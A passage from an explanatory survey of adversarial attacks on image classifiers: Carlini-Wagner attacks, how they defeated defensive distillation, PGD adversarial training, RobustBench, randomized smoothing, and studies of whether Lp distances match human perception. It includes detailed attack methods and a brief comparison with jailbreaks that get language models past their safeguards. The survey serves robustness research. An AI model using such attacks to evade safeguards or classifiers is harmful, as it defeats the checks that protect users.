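| Norm | Attack | MNIST, easiest class | MNIST, random class | CIFAR-10, easiest class | CIFAR-10, random class | ImageNet, easiest class | ImageNet, random class |
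|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini and Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 5.9 | 13 | 48 | 410 |
| L0 | JSMA (better of two versions) | 17 | 45 | 20 | 58 | not run | not run |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 | 1.76 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| L2 | DeepFool (untargeted) | 2.11 | – | 0.85 | – | 0.91 | – |
| L∞ | Carlini and Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| L∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

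Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image. They improved most on earlier attacks under L2 and L0. On CIFAR-10, for example, their L2 distance to the easiest class was a fifth of DeepFool's. Under L∞, their distances were close to those of iterative gradient sign. The single-step fast gradient sign method reached a random target class for only 42% of MNIST images and 2% of ImageNet images, though its inventors had designed it for speed.

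Carlini and Wagner did not run JSMA in full on ImageNet, and their paper lists it as failing on every image there because it needs too much computation. JSMA compares all pairs of input values, which would take about 2³⁶ operations per step for images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours. The listed result is therefore little evidence of how many pixels JSMA would have needed to change. Carlini and Wagner's own L0 attack changed 410 pixels on average to reach a random ImageNet class, less than 0.5% of the image. On MNIST it changed 16, or 2%.

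Two of the paper's claims are slightly stronger than its data support. The abstract describes the new attacks as "never worse" than earlier ones, but for the easiest class on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign averaged an L∞ distance of 0.0078 and the new attack averaged 0.0092. The new attack was worse by about a third of one brightness step, which matters little in practice. Carlini and Wagner also write that they could give an ImageNet image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which changes it by at most 1/255, or 0.0039. The average distance matched that for the easiest class, but it was 0.006 for random classes and 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps, for the class that the network considered least likely.

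Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran the same attacks on other networks, with 100 images from each data set. With one choice of target class on CIFAR-10, the L0 attack changed 1.9% of the pixels and took 367 seconds per image, while JSMA changed 7.9% and took 8.4 seconds. The L∞ attack took 225 seconds, and an untargeted version of iterative gradient sign took 0.2. The L2 attack did not always succeed on an ImageNet network built for mobile phones, where its success rate was 90% for one choice of target class and 97% for another.

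### Defensive distillation

The attacks became well known mainly because they defeated *defensive distillation*, one of the most promising defences of the time. Distillation began as a way to compress a model by training a small network to reproduce the probabilities that a large one assigns. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) adapted the technique into a defence, using two networks of the same size.

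Their method modifies the softmax by first dividing every logit by a constant T, called the temperature. At T = 1, this is the ordinary softmax. At T = 100, logits of 4, 3 and 0 give each class a probability of about a third. The defender then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature on the ordinary labels.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image, for example 0.6 for a 7 and 0.4 for a 1.
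3. Train a second network on those probabilities at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues argued that the probabilities carry information about how classes resemble each other, and that learning from them should produce a smoother function, with smaller gradients for an attacker to exploit. In their tests, JSMA's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported a similar result for the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, where the success rate fell from 88% to less than 1.5% at T = 100.

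Carlini and Wagner traced these results to the change of temperature in the last step. Training at T = 100 divides the network's logits by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. On average, the sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. The logits stay large when the temperature returns to 1. In the example, 4, 3 and 0 become 400, 300 and 0, and the probability of "truck" drops to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as exactly zero. The gradient of that probability also becomes zero, so an attack that relies on it has no direction in which to change the input.

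Multiplying all logits by 100 does not change which one is highest. If distillation did nothing else, every image would keep its label, and the nearest adversarial example would be as close as before under any norm.

Zero gradients stopped L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues had used in their tests. Another version of JSMA uses the logits and avoids that problem, but it failed because it treats changes to all logits as equally important. If brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and that of a very unlikely class by 15, this version rejects the pixel, even though the unlikely class's probability stays practically zero. Larger logits make such mistakes more common.

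Breaking defensive distillation did not require attacks as powerful as the three new ones. In an earlier short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made JSMA work again by dividing the logits by T again before computing gradients and making two other minor changes. The modified attack reached its target for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average. The same changes did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that a targeted version of that method can also get past distillation.

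The three attacks succeeded on every image against distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value, which fits the MNIST results. The average distance to a random target class on MNIST rose from 16 to 19 pixels under L0, from 1.76 to 2.2 under L2 and from 0.16 to 0.18 under L∞. On CIFAR-10, the L0 distance rose only from 13 to 15, but the L2 distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60 and the L∞ distance from 0.013 to 0.023, increases of about 80%. Even so, an L∞ distance of 0.023 is only about six brightness steps. Part of the increase may also be because the attacks missed closer adversarial examples on the distilled networks.

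They also varied the temperature on MNIST. In the original tests of the defence, JSMA's success rate had fallen from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, so a higher temperature appeared to give more protection. With the new L2 attack, the average distance had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

A second attack on the defence used no gradients from the distilled network, so a defence that only hides its gradients cannot stop this kind of attack. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, a property called *transferability*, and Carlini and Wagner expected this to happen more often when the first network is highly confident in its error. They made examples for an ordinary network with increasing values of κ and tried them on other networks. Nearly all fooled a second ordinary network once κ reached about 20, but κ had to reach 40 before all of them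 fooled a distilled network.

### Measured distances are upper bounds

If an attack finds an adversarial example at L2 distance 0.6, the nearest one is at most 0.6 away. But a failed attack doesn't prove that there are no adversarial examples nearby, because a better attack might find one. Distillation had appeared secure because its inventors tested it with attacks that missed nearby examples. Carlini and Wagner's own distances are also only upper bounds, so closer adversarial examples may exist.

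Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how far these distances are from the true minimum. They used Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image or produces one. By repeatedly narrowing the range, they located the minimum to within 0.001. Such proofs take so much computation that the researchers had to use a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST. They tried to make the network classify each of ten images as each of the nine wrong digits.

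Under L∞, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases for an ordinary network. In these cases, Carlini and Wagner's method found an average distance of 0.042, while the proven minimum averaged 0.038. The minimum was about 12% lower on average, but 30% or 40% lower in many cases. The gap arose because gradient descent had settled on a local minimum. When the researchers started the search with a small step towards the true minimum, gradient descent found it. Starting with random steps did not help much, which casts some doubt on the value of random restarts.

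They also examined a second, adversarially trained network. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, the proven minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the attack rose by nearly the same factor, from 0.042 to 0.18. An upper bound can therefore be a good basis for comparing networks if the attack comes about equally close to the minimum on both. Earlier attacks on distilled networks fell far short of meeting that condition. No one has shown that the 12% figure holds for large networks.

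Carlini and Wagner advised defenders to concentrate on L2, arguing that a defence that stops their L2 attack will stop the other two. This is plausible for the attacks themselves, since the L0 attack consists of repeated L2 attacks and the L∞ attack uses the same logit objective. But a guarantee against L2 changes covers only small L∞ changes. If a network provably resisted every L2 perturbation of an MNIST image up to 1.76, the inequality between the norms would guarantee resistance to L∞ changes only up to 1.76/28, or 0.063. The L∞ attack needed 0.16 on average to reach a random class, so the guarantee would not cover changes between 0.063 and that average.

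### What the attacks left open about perception

All these results concern the distance between an image and the nearest error. Carlini and Wagner did not test with human participants whether a small distance also means a small visible difference, and they declined to say which distance is best. They took from earlier work the view that Lp norms roughly match human perception. Their experiments cannot confirm this view, because an attack shows only how small a change can be, as measured by a norm, and still make the classifier err.

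The paper's only evidence of how the images look is the researchers' own inspection. On MNIST, they judged almost all of the L2 examples indistinguishable from the originals, but a few of the L∞ examples looked different to them and the L0 examples were noticeably altered. On CIFAR-10, they could not tell any of the L2 or L∞ examples from the originals.

Carlini and Wagner took the visible L0 changes as a sign that attacks under L0 are harder. Another possible explanation is that L0 does not limit how much each pixel changes. In the MNIST tests by Xu and colleagues, with one choice of target class, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.996 of the full range for the L0 attack, 0.656 for the L2 attack and 0.251 for the L∞ attack. The L0 attack's adversarial examples were the easiest to see, even though they were close to the original images under L0.

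Another experiment started from a completely black image and searched for the smallest change that would make the classifier label it as each digit. When Papernot's group did this with JSMA, people could clearly recognise the target digit for 0, 2, 3 and 5. With Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks, none of the digits were recognisable. Recognisable shapes in an attack's output may therefore appear because the attack failed to find the smallest perturbation, and not because the classifier's answer changes only when such shapes are present.

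### How researchers use the attacks today

The attacks are still part of the standard tests. *QShield* (2026) describes the L2 version as highly recommended for evaluating defences. *AdvScan* (2026) tests with it, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, and notes that it can work better against defences but needs much more computation. Newer attacks compete with it, but *AttackBench* (2024) criticises their inventors for comparing attacks under unequal conditions. It proposes giving every attack the same number of queries to the model and scoring each by how close it comes to the best solution.

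Some researchers use the attack's name for versions that don't search for the smallest perturbation. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, tests defences with CW-20, which takes 20 steps and limits the perturbation to 8/255. The original L2 attack takes up to 200,000 steps per image, 10,000 for each of 20 values of c. CW-20 searches for an error within a radius chosen in advance and doesn't estimate how far away the nearest error is.

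## Norm balls of fixed radius in training, benchmarks and proofs

Carlini and Wagner searched for the error nearest to each image. From 2017 onwards, many researchers instead fixed a radius ε and asked whether a model gives the right answer everywhere within that distance of each image. The two questions overlap, because the exact distance from every test image to its nearest error would determine the model's accuracy at any radius. The advantage of fixing the radius is that researchers can train a network to be robust within it.

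Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, objected that earlier defences came with no clear guarantee, because nobody could say which attacks they ruled out. They proposed to state the set S of allowed perturbations first and then to train the model against the worst of them:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label, L for the training loss and E for the average over images. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture perceptual similarity. They used an L∞ ball in their experiments and left better notions of similarity to future research.

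### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

To approximate the inner maximum, they used the projected gradient descent (PGD) described earlier. Under L∞, one step is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient), −ε, ε),

where α is the step size. On CIFAR-10 they set ε to 8/255 and α to 2/255. Suppose the attack has already raised a pixel value by 7/255 and the gradient favours raising it further. The step takes the change to 9/255, and the projection cuts it back to 8/255. Under L2, the attack moves a distance α along the gradient and then, if the perturbation is longer than ε, multiplies every entry by ε/‖δ‖2. With a radius of 0.5, for example, a perturbation of length 0.7 shrinks to five sevenths of its size in every entry.

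Adversarial training runs this attack on each batch of images and then updates the model's parameters using the perturbed copies. Danskin's theorem implies that such an update reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

PGD might also get stuck far below the maximum loss. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It reached many different end points, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The results are evidence about typical searches and don't rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that gradients don't lead to.

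On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Its accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack was 56.1%, so PGD caused many errors that FGSM did not. Training on FGSM examples at such large radii gave no protection against PGD.

Mądry and colleagues also gave an example of a radius too large to make sense. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.7, but an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can truly reach that accuracy.

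### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The usual measure of success is now *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly for an Lp ball is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so researchers have to bound it. An attack gives an upper bound, because it may miss errors, and a proof gives a lower bound.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public ranking that tests all models in the same way. Their standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far:

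1. PGD with automatic step sizes, using cross-entropy.
2. The same search with a loss built on differences between logits. Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so the scaling effect behind defensive distillation cannot weaken it.
3. A targeted attack that looks for the smallest perturbation.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

None of the four attacks needs manual tuning. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) explains that individual attacks fail badly on some classifiers, but in those cases at least one of the others works.

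RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these features can stop standard attacks without removing the errors. It also flags a result if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. This happened with a defence whose inventors had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced the figure to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%.

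Croce and colleagues adopted radii that were already conventional in the literature, assuming that no perturbation within them should change the true label. Mądry's group, for instance, had already used 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted the models in each ranking in July 2026. The table compares his counts with those that Croce and colleagues gave in 2021.

| Data set | Norm | Radius | Largest L2 distance allowed | Models, 2021 | Models, 2026 |
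|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 | 1.74 | 63 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 8/255 | 1.74 | 14 | 38 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 4/255 | 6.1 (at 224 × 224 pixels) | 6 | 30 |

In 2026, L∞ accounted for 166 of the 186 models, and the L2 ranking had gained only two models in about five years. Croce and colleagues named L0 and L1 as candidates for further rankings, but Bunzel's four tracks include neither. The radii also differ in how demanding they are. An L2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only 2.3/255, and Bunzel regards the L2 threat as the weaker one.

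The highest robust accuracy in his list for CIFAR-10 under L∞, which has entries up to 2024, is 75.28%. The same model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, about six points below the 99.5% that ordinary classifiers reach. Robust accuracy has risen substantially from 45.8% in 2017, and the improvement is probably larger than the two figures suggest, since AutoAttack usually finds more errors than PGD alone.

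Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined how much larger models and more data could further improve adversarial robustness. They fitted curves to the results of many smaller training runs and used them to choose efficient settings for larger ones. Their best model reached 74% robust accuracy after training on 300 million synthetic images. The curves level off near 90%, roughly the accuracy of human viewers in a small check they ran. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The extrapolation covers nine orders of magnitude, so the estimate of 3,000 years is rough, but it suggests that scale alone will not close the gap.

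### Proofs by adding noise

Programs such as Reluplex can prove that an Lp ball contains no errors, but only for small networks. Lecuyer and colleagues avoided this limit with *randomized smoothing*, which works for networks of any size, and Li and colleagues strengthened its guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved a still stronger one. The method takes an ordinary classifier, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image, and lets the classifier label many noisy copies. The *smoothed* classifier returns the most frequent label. If the top label has probability pA and the runner-up pB, the smoothed answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

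R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For σ = 0.25, suppose the classifier labels 97.7% of the noisy copies "cat" and the other 2.3% "dog". These probabilities correspond to +2 and −2 standard deviations, so R is 0.125 × 4 = 0.5.

The proof considers the worst classifier that fits these probabilities. With two classes, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation δ. Adding δ to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies towards the boundary by ‖δ‖2/σ standard deviations, and the probability of "cat" falls to

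Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖2/σ).

It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖2 < σ · Φ⁻¹(pA), which in the example is again 0.5.

Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so only the Euclidean length of δ enters the calculation. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier has the same probabilities on the original image and still changes its smoothed answer. The guarantee covers an L2 ball because of the shape of the noise, not because of anything about human vision.

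Nobody can compute pA and pB exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with a 0.1% chance that a certified radius is too large. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. At an L2 radius of 0.5, they certified correct answers for 49% of images, using a classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered images. The certified share fell to 37% at a radius of 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3.

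These radii give little protection under L∞. By the inequality L2 ≤ √d · L∞, where √d is 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 guarantee of 0.5 covers all L∞ changes only up to

0.5/55.4 = 0.0090, or about 2.3/255.

That is less than a third of the usual L∞ radius. For an ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels, the same guarantee covers L∞ changes up to only 0.33/255, a third of the smallest step an image file can store. Covering the standard 4/255 would require an L2 radius of 6.1, more than twice the radius at which Cohen and colleagues' certified share had fallen to 12%. The converted figure is only what the proof implies, and the classifier may resist larger L∞ changes.

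### Robustness that does not carry over

The robustness gained from adversarial training also depends on the norm used. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 model against L∞ changes of up to 4/255, and it classified 71.0% of images correctly under L∞ attacks. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between that L∞ ball and an L1 ball of radius 7.84. A model trained against L1 reached 53.1% under the same choice of attacks. Training against both gave 61.1%, still below the 66.2% that a single model could have reached if robustness to one norm did not reduce robustness to the other.

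They also constructed a simple task in which a trade-off between L∞ and L1 robustness is unavoidable. One strong feature is usually +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. Thousands of weak features each have a small mean, +η for the first class and −η for the second, and a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, their sum averages 200 for the first class and −200 for the second, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

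An L∞ attacker who may move every feature by 0.04 can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, but can hardly affect the strong one. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but can shift the sum of the weak ones by only 2. A classifier is therefore vulnerable to the L1 attacker if it relies on the strong feature, and to the L∞ attacker if it relies on the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier's average error under the two attacks is at least one half, no better than always giving the same answer. They acknowledge that real images are far more complicated, so the theorem shows only that robustness to one attack can conflict with robustness to the other.

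On MNIST, a model trained against L∞ changes of 0.3 correctly classified only 11.3% of images under L2 attacks of radius 2, barely better than the 8.5% of an undefended model. Mądry's group had reported good accuracy for the same kind of network under L2 attacks, even at a radius of 4.5, but they had used PGD, which relies on gradients. The first layer of the L∞ model filters out pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so small changes to them don't affect the output, and the gradient there is zero. PGD then can't tell which way to change these pixels, while attacks that use no gradients still find the errors.

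Later work continued to train against several norms at once. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares its models with Tramèr and Boneh's at the same radii. It warns that the accuracies of Tramèr and Boneh's models might fall further if the attacks used more random restarts.

Attackers can also use changes outside the norm balls, such as rotating the image, or combine two kinds of change. Mixing scaled-down L∞ and L1 perturbations lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained against both from 61.1% to 58.0%.

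### L1 and the values between 1 and 2

L1 has had less attention, partly because PGD works badly with it. The best L1 step changes only one value at a time, so the attack takes many steps. Tramèr and Boneh's version changes all values whose gradients exceed a chosen percentile.

Shirian and colleagues' 2026 experiments, in which capping the change to each value barely weakened L1 attacks, also affect how far L1 robustness figures can be trusted. For one attack on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 raised the success rate from 63.5% to 67.25%. Every perturbation that obeys the cap was also available without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed some adversarial examples. Shirian and colleagues attribute such reversals to the limits of the search. They also found that the cap has to apply during the search. Clipping a finished perturbation instead lowered the success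 rate by up to 88 percentage points, because the attack could not shift the removed change to other values.

*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) looked at exponents between 1 and 2. In the formula for the best small step, p = 1.5 gives a dual exponent of 3, so each value changes in proportion to the square of its gradient. With the earlier gradient of (6, −3, 2) and a limit of 0.1, the best step is (0.090, −0.023, 0.010). It concentrates more on the first value than the L2 step (0.086, −0.043, 0.029) does, but still changes the other two, which the L1 step leaves unchanged.

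Duhme and colleagues attacked nine kinds of network on four data sets, choosing the radius for each exponent so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. They then measured how sparse each perturbation was (how concentrated it was in a few values) and how smoothly it varied across the image. Exponents from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best balance on average, though the best exponent depended on the network and the images. The usual choices of 1 and 2 were seldom best. Sparsity and smoothness were calculated by formula, so a good balance between them is not yet evidence that people notice the changes less.

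### What the benchmark is for

Many papers on norm balls present their work as security research. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found that all of them used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may add any perturbation up to a given Lp size. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers must keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, but found no convincing example.

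The examples in the literature didn't persuade them. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and the car must cope with missing signs anyway. A driver who wants to avoid speed cameras can coat the number plate with a spray that overexposes the photograph. Malware authors can rewrite their code however they like as long as it still works, and have no reason to keep the change small in the features a detector measures.

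Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attack in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this attack easier because it lowers accuracy on such images. It raised the error rate of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network on them from 4.8% to 12.7%, so an attacker would need about 8 attempts on average instead of 21.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point. He argued that an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison he cites, a defended model was worth its loss of accuracy only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from an attacker using the assumed method. A defender can use such a threshold to choose a model, but only with an estimate of how common the attack is, which a benchmark cannot provide.

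The benchmark can also be defended on grounds other than security. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended Lp robustness as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, they have not carried over, because the best methods train on the metric itself. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, however, Carlini and colleagues value robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. A model can be more accurate than people on ordinary images and still do worse than random guessing on perturbed ones, which suggests that it classifies images very differently from people.

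Rando and colleagues make the strongest case for keeping precisely defined problems. They concede that resistance to perturbations within an Lp ball is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and that the problem remains unsolved after a decade. But a fixed ball lets researchers compare methods and discover when a defence has failed, as with the model whose accuracy fell from a reported 52.4% to 7.4%. Whether such resistance is even necessary depends on the radius, since a model should change its answer if a permitted perturbation changes what the image shows.

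Rando and colleagues compare norm-bounded attacks with *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to produce harmful output despite its safeguards. A jailbreak can be any text, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether the output is harmful, but that model can also be wrong or open to attack. Automated searches tend to find weaker attacks than people do, so defenders can't rely on them to find the worst case to train against. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't make progress on the narrow, formal problem of norm-bounded attacks, they have little hope of doing so on this broader one. They recommend that researchers state in each paper whether they aim for practical security or scientific understanding, as Gilmer and colleagues had also asked in 2018.

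## Whether Lp distances predict what people notice

Image engineers doubted L2 distance long before research on adversarial attacks against neural networks began. They often score compressed or restored pictures by mean squared error, which ranks images of equal size the same way L2 does. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) altered a photograph of Einstein in six ways, each with a mean squared error between 306 and 313, or a typical change of 17 or 18 of the 255 brightness steps. Two copies, one brighter and one with stretched contrast, still look like good photographs. The other four, with blur, heavy JPEG compression or one of two kinds of noise, look badly damaged.

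The Einstein images are evidence only against L2, since another exponent might have given some of the copies different distances. But Wang and Bovik also built pairs of images that have equal distances under every p and still look very different.

In one pair of altered copies, the first has 20 brightness steps added to every pixel, and the second has 20 steps added or subtracted at random at each pixel. The first looks a little brighter and the second looks grainy, but an Lp norm uses only the absolute size of each change, so both copies are the same distance from the original.

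For another pair, they added noise to a photograph and then rearranged the pixels of the original and the noisy copy in the same way, sorting them by brightness. This leaves every Lp distance between the two unchanged, but the noise is far more obvious in the sorted version. Within a single picture, the surroundings of a change also affect how visible it is. When they spread noise evenly over a photograph, it stood out on the face and other smooth areas and almost disappeared in textured ones, an effect vision scientists call *masking*. Finally, they added one error pattern to two photographs. The pattern followed the structure of the first photograph and disturbed it much less than the second.

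These demonstrations mostly concern how good a picture looks, not whether people notice a change. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, had already pointed out that a contrast-stretched picture plainly differs from the original but still has high quality. Such a picture would be no use to an attacker who needs an indistinguishable image. Researchers have to ask people to find out what they notice.

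### A test of every exponent at once

Sen and colleagues used the hypothesis that a single exponent p applies to all images and that each image x has a threshold r(x), such that a typical observer sees no difference between x and x′ when ‖x′ − x‖p is below r(x) and notices one when it reaches r(x). This threshold is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change at which an observer reports that the image looks different. If the hypothesis is true, the images that look unchanged from x exactly fill a norm ball around x.

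They used three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, that often appear in papers on adversarial examples. Each had 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values. For each photograph they prepared ten patterns of change. Eight were artificial and altered one, 288, 30,603 or all of the values. Each artificial pattern moved every affected value by the same amount a, up if the value was in the darker half of the range and down otherwise, so that no value could leave the range. They generated the other two patterns by running the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent against the Inception v3 network.

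Participants saw the original image first. Each press of the right arrow key strengthened the pattern by one step, and each press of the left arrow key weakened it by one step, as far back as the original. They submitted the image once it looked just noticeably different. With the artificial patterns, they could give up if they still saw no difference at 128 steps, and many did so when only one value changed.

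Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks in which the picture turned very noisy at step 20. The researchers dropped anyone who responded outside steps 18 to 22 in any of these checks, which left 42 people.

A pattern that changes s values by a steps each has an Lp size of a · s^(1/p). Two patterns with the same s therefore have the same size under any p exactly when they have the same a. If the hypothesis holds for some p, people must notice both patterns at the same a, which the researchers can check without knowing p or the threshold.

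In the cat image, they compared changes to 288 red values scattered at random with changes to 288 red values around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 steps and the change around the eyes at 37. If people were equally sensitive to both patterns, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments. L0 also fails to predict what people notice, since both patterns change 288 values at every step but people noticed them only once the changes were large enough.

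Colour also affects what people notice. On the panda image, participants noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at a median of 57.5 steps, but at 31 when the 288 changes were in just 96 pixels, with all three colours altered in each.

A third comparison contradicts the ranking by Lp distance even more directly. Altering a 101 × 101 pixel square in the middle of the panda became noticeable at a median of 6 steps, while altering the whole picture by the same rule took 9.5. The larger pattern contains the smaller one, so at equal a its distance is at least as large in every Lp norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that people noticed the edge of the square against the black and white fur, which is absent when the whole picture is altered.

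### How far off each norm was

The medians also show how badly each exponent fits. On the macaw, with pixel values from 0 to 1, people noticed the projected gradient descent pattern at an L2 distance of 4.1 and the whole-image pattern only at 17.3. On the panda, the median L1 distance was 35 for the 96 scattered pixels and about 4,190 for the fast gradient sign pattern. The table gives the median distances at which people noticed four patterns on the cat. If an exponent were correct, all four numbers in its column would be equal.

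| Change to the cat | Values changed | L1 | L2 | L3 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered red values | 288 | 70 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Red values around the eyes | 288 | 42 | 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| All colours, 8 × 12 rectangle | 288 | 40 | 2.3 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| All colours, 101 × 101 square | 30,603 | 1,440 | 8.2 | 1.5 | 0.047 |
| Largest divided by smallest | – | 36 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

The large square causes most of the difficulty because it is by far the largest of the four changes under L1 and the smallest under L∞. An exponent of 3 lies between these extremes, but it cannot remove the gap between the first two rows, because their ratio is 62 to 37, or about 1.7, under every p.

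Sen and colleagues also found that p = 3 fitted best of the measures they tried. They divided each distance by the size of the original image under the same measure, to make the scales comparable, and looked for the measure that varied least across all participants and patterns. They left out the trials in which people gave up, and a different rescaling might have favoured a somewhat different exponent. Even with p = 3, the distances varied considerably.

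An exponent near 3 is familiar from vision science. Wang and colleagues describe models that combine many local errors into one score with the same formula as an Lp norm, usually with an exponent between 1 and 4. Before applying the formula, these models separate the image into coarse and fine detail at different orientations, then divide each error by the amount that would be just noticeable at that place. These steps supply much of the information that an Lp norm on raw pixel differences lacks.

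Three measures outside the Lp family failed the same kind of test:

- Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one image, treated as a histogram, into the other. On the cat, it was much larger for a just-noticeable change to the whole image than for one to the small rectangle.
- SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, gave different values on the panda for the whole-image pattern and the fast gradient sign pattern, although people found both just noticeable.
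- The L2 distance between the features that Inception v3 computes in its last hidden layer had a median of 1.8 for scattered red values on the macaw and 13.6 for projected gradient descent.

The last comparison put network features at a disadvantage. The researchers had computed the attack against Inception v3, the same network that supplied the features, and an attack that changes a network's answer is likely to change its features a lot. Features from a network the attack did not target might have done better.

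Three photographs are enough to refute a claim about all images, but too few to establish that 3 is the best exponent in general. Participants used their own screens, but each judged all the patterns, so differences between screens are unlikely to explain why the eyes and the scattered points gave such different results. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that their observers had seen the original, which a real inspector may never see.

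### When L2 does well

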